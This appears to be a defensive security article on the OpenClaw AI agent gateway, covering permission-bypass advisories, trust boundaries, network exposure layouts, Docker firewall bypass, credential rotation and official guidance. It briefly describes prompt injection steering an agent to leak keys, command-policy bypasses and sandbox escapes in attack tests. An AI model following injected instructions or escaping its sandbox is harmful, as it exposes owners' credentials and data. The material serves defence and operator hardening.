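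Two other advisories fit the explanation even more closely. In February, GitLab's *GHSA-mqpw-46fh-299h* (2026) reported that a device could approve commands without having permission to do so. The gateway checked for that permission when the device sent the request directly, but a chat command reached the same function through an internal connection with more rights. At the end of March, GitLab's *GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9* (2026) described a different chat command with the same problem, which let a client without administrator rights change who could message the agent. In both cases, only one of the two routes had the right check. Putting the check inside the function that made the change would have covered both.

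GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr doesn't fit as well. The guard on the configuration tool was a single check, and it failed because its list was out of date. A central policy check with a forbidden list would have had the same gap, possibly with worse results, because every part of the program would have relied on that check.

The command policy is another counterexample, and it shows a limit of permitted lists. It had a list of approved commands, but researchers found three ways around it, which the project patched between 22 and 24 February. The policy checked a command's text, but the operating system's shell, which interprets commands, could read the same text differently. One approved program could also start others. A permitted list works for settings because each has a fixed name that the gateway can look up, but it is less effective for commands because the software checking a command must first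 work out what it will do.

The study's second explanation covers these cases better. Each part of OpenClaw, it says, was built for a closed world, in which inputs came from a limited and friendly set of sources. The forbidden list would work only if the developers knew all the sensitive settings, the command policy only if they knew all the ways to write a command, and the adapters only if names stayed with the same person. Scattered checks don't explain this mistake, though they made it easier to repeat and harder to fix everywhere.

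We can't tell from this evidence how much each cause contributed. Suwansathit and colleagues counted advisories by location and severity, but they based their argument about causes on the cases they read closely, which they might have chosen partly because they illustrate the argument. A better test would be to draw a random sample from the 470 advisories and have two people independently judge whether a shared policy check would have prevented each flaw. Comparing OpenClaw with an agent program that has such a check would also help, if researchers had examined that program as thoroughly.

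## Where an operator should draw the trust boundaries

Although an operator can't rewrite OpenClaw's permission checks, they can decide who and what shares a gateway. This decision matters because OpenClaw isn't designed to protect people on the same gateway from each other. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports one trust boundary per gateway, containing either a single operator or a team whose members trust one another.

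### What is inside the boundary

The gateway's machine and its configuration are inside the trust boundary. OpenClaw treats anyone who can change the files in its data directory as a trusted operator, since that person could change the login itself. Read access is nearly as useful to an attacker because, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw threat model*, the program stores all its access tokens and API keys in unencrypted files.

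Paired devices that run commands for the agent are also inside the trust boundary. The model is outside it, so the project restricted which settings an agent can write.

People who only message the agent through a chat app don't hold a token, but they share the agent's authority to use its tools. If the agent can read a company drive, anyone on its list of approved senders can ask it for a file. According to OpenClaw, an agent that runs outside the sandbox can by default read, search and message every other agent's sessions on the same gateway, including other users' transcripts. Operators can narrow this access in the settings.

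### Why asking for fewer rights doesn't help

OpenClaw divides an operator's rights into scopes, such as reading, writing, approving commands and administering the gateway. A web request's header can list the scopes the caller wants, but the gateway ignores a narrower list if the caller uses the shared secret. The agent also treats that caller as its owner, according to OpenClaw.

Honouring the header would add little security, because the caller writes it and a thief with the token would request full access. To limit what a person can do, the gateway has to identify them, which it can't do when five people share one secret.

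The gateway can tell people apart if a proxy or private network verifies them first. OpenClaw's *Identity and roles* describes named roles, each of which limits the scopes a person's login can grant. If Priya's login would grant her reading, writing and administration, but her role allows only reading and writing, she gets only those two. If her login granted only reading, the role would not add writing.

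Even so, OpenClaw calls these roles guardrails for collaboration and doesn't claim they isolate users. If Priya can message an agent that runs commands on the gateway's machine, she can presumably ask it to read the configuration file.

PraisonAI's *Gateway operator scopes* explains that an operator can give each gateway token its own scopes, so losing a read-only dashboard's token exposes much less than losing OpenClaw's shared secret would. But if the operator hasn't configured a policy, every authenticated client gets all the scopes.

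### Five people and a contractor

Suppose five colleagues share an OpenClaw gateway. Each has connected three accounts to it, so it holds 15 credentials. If one colleague leaks the gateway's token, whoever finds it can use the agent's access to all 15 accounts. If each colleague had a properly isolated gateway, the same leak would expose three accounts.

Separate gateways reduce the number of credentials a leak exposes, but they don't make a leak less likely. If each person independently has a 2% chance of leaking a token in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 9.6% with either shared or separate gateways. The expected number of exposed credentials is about 1.4 a year on the shared gateway and 0.3 across the separate ones.

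Now a contractor joins for three months and needs access to one code repository.

| Arrangement | Who holds a token that matters | Credentials one leaked token reaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five people share a gateway | all five | 15 |
| Five people have separate gateways | one person per gateway | 3 |
| The contractor joins the shared gateway | all six | 16 |
| The team shares a gateway and the contractor has their own | the five, or the contractor | 15, or 1 |

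If the team gives the contractor its token, the gateway's trust boundary expands to include the contractor, their laptop and any software on it that can read the token. When the contract ends, the team has to replace the token for everyone, because it can't revoke one person's copy.

If the contractor gets a separate gateway, the team's trust boundary does not change. When the contract ends, the team can delete that gateway and revoke its one credential.

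If the contractor could message the team's agent, they would be inside the trust boundary even without a token, because they could use the agent's tools. A second agent with fewer tools would reduce the risk, but it would run on the same gateway, which doesn't count as isolation in OpenClaw.

These numbers hold only if the gateways are isolated from one another. If all five run under one user account on one machine, an agent on any of them can probably read the other four's files, and a leak again exposes 15 credentials. OpenClaw therefore recommends separate credentials as well as separate gateways, and ideally separate operating-system users or machines. Five gateways also need five sets of updates. One gateway may well be the better choice for colleagues who would willingly share their passwords with each other.

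### Five layouts compared

The operator next decides how people will reach the gateway from other machines. OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook*, a checklist for operators, advises choosing the narrowest form of access that meets the need.

| Layout | What it stops | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loopback with an SSH tunnel | connections from anyone without an SSH login | other programs on either machine |
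| Tailscale Serve | connections from outside the private network | lost or stolen devices that are still signed in, and hostile programs on the gateway's machine |
| Proxy that verifies identity | visitors who can't log in to the proxy or aren't on its list | mistakes in the proxy's setup, and any route around it |
| Local-network bind with a firewall | connections from addresses not on the list | every program on a permitted machine |
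| Container | much of the damage a command could do to the rest of the machine | other containers on its network, and any published port |

For one person, an SSH tunnel is probably the best choice. The gateway needs no public port, and SSH checks the owner's key or password before forwarding any traffic. The tunnel usually also opens a loopback port on the owner's laptop, so a hostile web page open in the laptop's browser could try to connect to the gateway, though the browser's permission prompt or the gateway's origin check may block it.

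Tailscale Serve is more convenient for someone with several devices. The gateway stays on loopback. It uses the Tailscale program on its own machine to look up who owns the visitor's address, and accepts the login only if that owner matches the login name in Tailscale's header.

The Tailscale login works for the control panel and its WebSocket connection, but HTTP API callers still go through the gateway's configured login. The Tailscale login also relies on the gateway's machine being trustworthy. If untrusted software may run on that machine, OpenClaw tells operators to turn off the Tailscale login and require the token or password.

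Binding to the local network is simple but gives the weakest evidence of who is connecting. A firewall can restrict the port to a few addresses, but an address identifies at most a machine. Without encryption, someone on the network between the browser and the gateway could also read the shared secret.

### Proxies that verify identity

An identity-verifying proxy suits an organisation that already has a central login. Employees log in to the proxy, which passes their names to the gateway. When someone leaves, the organisation closes one account, and nobody else has to change a token.

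The proxy then makes the login decision for the gateway, so a mistake in its setup can let anyone in. As with any proxy, the operator has to keep the list of trusted proxies short and make the proxy overwrite forwarded headers. According to OpenClaw, the proxy must also overwrite identity headers and authenticate users before it forwards anything, and a firewall must block direct connections to the gateway's port. If the proxy also serves other groups of users, the gateway needs its own list of permitted users.

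Operators can easily overlook the need for a separate list of who may control the agent. A company's proxy may correctly verify all 2,000 employees, although only four of them should have that control. Without the list, a successful company login could be enough to reach the agent.

OpenClaw recommends this kind of proxy, along with encryption and rate limits, for any gateway on the public internet, which it describes as a rare, high-risk case. It advises against forwarding a public port straight to the gateway.

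### Containers and the firewall

Running an agent in a container limits what a bad command can damage, provided the operator doesn't give the container access to sensitive files. But the container's network defaults are more open than those of an ordinary installation.

OpenClaw listens on 0.0.0.0 inside a container because Docker sends traffic for a published port to the container's own network address, and a gateway listening only on the container's loopback address would never receive it.

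This lets other containers on the same network reach the gateway, even if the operator hasn't published a port. A compromised web application in one of them could try to log in.

Publishing a port can also bypass the host's firewall. Suppose an operator has used UFW, a common Linux firewall tool, to block incoming connections to port 18789, and then publishes the port from Docker:

1. A connection from the internet arrives at the host on port 18789.
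2. Docker's rules change its destination to the container's address.
3. Linux now treats the connection as traffic to forward, because its destination is no longer the host.
4. The operator's rule covers only traffic addressed to the host, so it doesn't apply.
5. Docker's own rules accept the connection, and it reaches the gateway.

The firewall's status page may list the port as blocked even though it is open. To close the port, the operator has to put the restriction in `DOCKER-USER`, a set of rules that Linux checks before Docker's accept rules.

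OpenClaw's example firewall rules allow traffic from private addresses and public traffic to the standard web ports, then drop other new connections. If Docker uses IPv6, the operator needs matching IPv6 rules, because Linux keeps those in separate tables. A rule can fail silently if it names a network interface that the server doesn't have. OpenClaw therefore recommends scanning the server's public address after setting the rules to check which ports are open.

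An operator who needs access to the gateway only from the host, or through a tunnel to the host, can avoid most of this exposure by publishing the port on the host's loopback address.

### The exposure runbook in order

OpenClaw gives a minimum configuration to start from before allowing any outside access:

1. **Bind:** the gateway listens only on loopback.
2. **Secret:** callers need a long random token.
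3. **Session separation:** each sender on each chat app has their own conversation, so one person's messages don't become context for another's.
4. **Sandbox:** every session except the main one runs in the sandbox.
5. **Commands:** the agent gets a set of tools meant for messaging and can't run any commands. Elevated tools, which have extra rights, are also off.

The third step depends partly on the fourth. Separate conversations keep Ana's messages out of the input for Ben's request, but an agent outside the sandbox could still open Ana's transcript with its session tools. By default, the sandbox limits those tools to the current session and any sessions it started.

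The baseline is much stricter than OpenClaw's ordinary settings for a single trusted owner, and it makes the agent less useful. For example, an owner who was away and asked how much disk space was left on their home computer would get no answer, because the ban covers harmless commands too. To restore that function, the owner would have to choose which senders, agents and commands to allow, and whether each command needs approval.

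After that, OpenClaw advises widening one control at a time. Suppose the owner wants a colleague to be able to update a shared calendar through the agent. She first adds the colleague's account to the list of approved senders and checks that the agent accepts messages from the colleague but not from an unapproved account. She gives the agent a tool that can change the calendar only after both checks pass. If she made both changes at once and a stranger added an event, she would have to investigate both.

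Testing with an unapproved account is important because the owner's successful login doesn't show whether the gateway is open to others. The bookkeeper in the first section, who turned off her login, could also connect without trouble.

If the gateway may already be overexposed, the operator first returns it to loopback, disables incoming chat messages, denies commands and stops any public forwarding. The operator next replaces the token and the affected service credentials, then reviews the logs and recent configuration changes. Access can then be restored, starting again with the narrowest layout that works.

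### Broadcasts, outbound traffic and rotation

OpenClaw can announce itself on the local network so that the owner's devices can find it. This feature starts automatically on macOS and is optional elsewhere. The default mode broadcasts the gateway's port and role. A fuller mode adds the SSH port and the program's location on disk, which can reveal the owner's user name.

A gateway's broadcast reaches only the local network, but on shared office or hotel Wi-Fi, other people can learn from it that the machine runs an agent. The broadcast doesn't give them access. An owner who types in the gateway's address by hand doesn't need the broadcast and can turn it off.

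Limits on outbound connections help if an attacker has already got through. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends that MCP servers use a filtering proxy, which permits only specific web addresses and methods. An agent that only files invoices might need to reach just the model provider, the accounting service and one chat app. If an attacker injected an instruction to send a key to another server, the proxy would refuse the connection.

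A short list of allowed destinations works less well for a general assistant. An agent that researches holidays has to reach thousands of sites, and one that can message strangers on Telegram can leak a key through Telegram. An operator could give the research to a separate agent that has no access to private data, so that a short list becomes practical for the agent that has access.

Credential rotation means replacing secrets regularly and whenever one may have leaked. For OpenClaw's token or password, the operator sets a new one, updates the remote clients and checks that the old one no longer works. This check catches the common mistake of skipping the restart. According to OpenClaw, a password stored in the program's environment changes only after a restart, so a leaked password stays valid until then.

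A new gateway token doesn't replace the provider keys and chat logins that an intruder may have copied. Backups can also contain old secrets. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) notes that a backup of the agent's working folder leaves out its credentials, while a backup of the whole data directory includes them. The working-folder backup is therefore safer to restore after a suspected theft.

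### Which reports count as flaws

OpenClaw's maintainers use the single-operator model to decide which security reports to accept. They normally close reports that depend on hostile users sharing a gateway, and reports that treat a session identifier as a password when it only selects a conversation. They also close complaints that agents can read each other's sessions by default.

It is fair for the maintainers to reject a report from a researcher who logs in with the shared token and reads a colleague's chat, because the researcher has used the program as documented. If they accepted such reports, they would be promising isolation that the design can't provide, and some operators might rely on it.

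The maintainers have accepted reports in which someone exceeded a limit that the program promised. GitLab's *GHSA-hw9r-h9mr-4jff* (2 July 2026) describes a client with restricted scopes that could bypass the checks on administrative commands. The advisory excludes the HTTP functions that accept the shared secret, because a caller there has full rights by design. A gateway not updated since June may still have this flaw.

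The trust boundary is harder to follow in OSV's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j* (3 March 2026). A client with the shared secret could present a device that the owner hadn't approved and claim administrator rights for it. The maintainers treated this as a flaw because it bypassed device pairing. Yet according to the current documentation, the same secret gives full operator rights through the HTTP API without pairing. An operator could easily conclude from the advisory that pairing protects the gateway against a stolen secret, which is only partly true.

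Suwansathit and colleagues, who studied the 470 advisories, recommend a common policy check between the program's parts. The Australian Signals Directorate's joint government guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), similarly recommends that organisations verify identity and permission for each request through one central decision point. It warns that a program checking permissions only at startup may keep acting on an outdated approval.

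A March flaw let a client change the list of approved senders through a chat command, even though the gateway already had the right check on the direct route. OSV lists 2026.3.24 as the fixed version.

But the two sides are partly arguing about different problems. A central check would make the program's existing limits more reliable. It wouldn't make a shared gateway safe for people who distrust each other, as long as one person's agent can run commands on a machine that stores everyone's credentials. The maintainers' model also doesn't justify applying a rule on one route and omitting it on another.

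The maintainers' position depends on operators knowing the trust model, and this is its weakest part. Someone who installs OpenClaw for a team and sees logins, devices and roles could reasonably assume that these separate the users. A warning when a second person joins would reach more operators than a page of documentation.

### Microsoft's advice not to deploy

On 19 February 2026 Microsoft wrote of OpenClaw that for most environments "the appropriate decision may be not to deploy it". For organisations that still want to evaluate it, the same article rules out ordinary personal and work computers. It recommends a dedicated virtual machine or a separate physical one, with accounts created for the agent and no sensitive data, and says to expect to rebuild the machine regularly.

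Microsoft argues that the agent reads text from strangers and installs skills from outside sources while holding lasting credentials. Fixes since February have closed many individual flaws, but the agent still combines all three. Microsoft sells most of the monitoring products the article recommends, though the article's main advice doesn't depend on them.

Test results give some support to this caution. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites an experiment with 47 attack scenarios in which OpenClaw's default protections stopped 17% on average. Prompt injection and sandbox escapes were the hardest to stop. The difficulty of stopping sandbox escapes is a reason to prefer a separate machine to a sandbox on the owner's laptop.

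A personal assistant isn't much use without personal data. An owner who strictly follows Microsoft's advice can't let the agent read her mailbox, even though that may be why she installed it. She could compromise by giving the agent its own mail account and forwarding only the messages it needs, or by sharing a calendar that it can read but not change. A stranger who took over the gateway would then get the forwarded messages or the shared calendar, but not her whole mailbox.

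In June, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced an early preview of process isolation for ordinary PCs. The isolation restricts the files and network connections available to model-written code. This could make a separate machine less necessary for some tasks, but it wouldn't protect credentials that the owner has deliberately given the agent.

### What government agencies and OWASP advise

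In the joint guidance of 1 May 2026, which isn't specific to OpenClaw, cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They recommend a separate identity for each agent, credentials that expire when a job is done, and isolation that keeps one compromised agent from reaching others. Agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges or write to their logs.

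Much of the guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners agrees with OpenClaw's advice, including on gradual deployment. They differ mainly on whether a person must approve commands. The agencies want a person to approve actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, and they want the system's designers or operators to decide which actions those are. By default, OpenClaw requires no approval for any command on the host for a trusted owner.

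A small operator can't follow some of the recommendations, such as making each agent prove cryptographically that it runs unmodified code. The guidance is for governments, critical infrastructure and industry. A person with one agent at home would get most of the benefit from separate accounts, narrow permissions and a gateway that isn't on the internet.

The NSA similarly recommends placing MCP tools in zones according to the data they handle, so that a weather tool and a tool for health records don't share a server. It also tells organisations to scan their own networks regularly for MCP servers that don't require a login. An organisation can do this far more thoroughly than an outside researcher, because it can look behind its own firewall and contact the owner of each server it finds.

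OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, has published a 2026 Top 10 for agentic applications, which the joint guidance cites. Zheng and colleagues report an OWASP finding that new agent installations often have exposed management ports and more privileges than they need. For MCP, the NSA points developers to OWASP's session management standard and recommends that messages expire so that an attacker can't record one and resend it later.

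China's national computer emergency team has issued an alert about serious security risks in OpenClaw, according to Zheng and colleagues. Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, is more permissive. It published a case study to support responsible experiments with OpenClaw, but notes that the program has limited built-in controls and that users should be ready to add their own.
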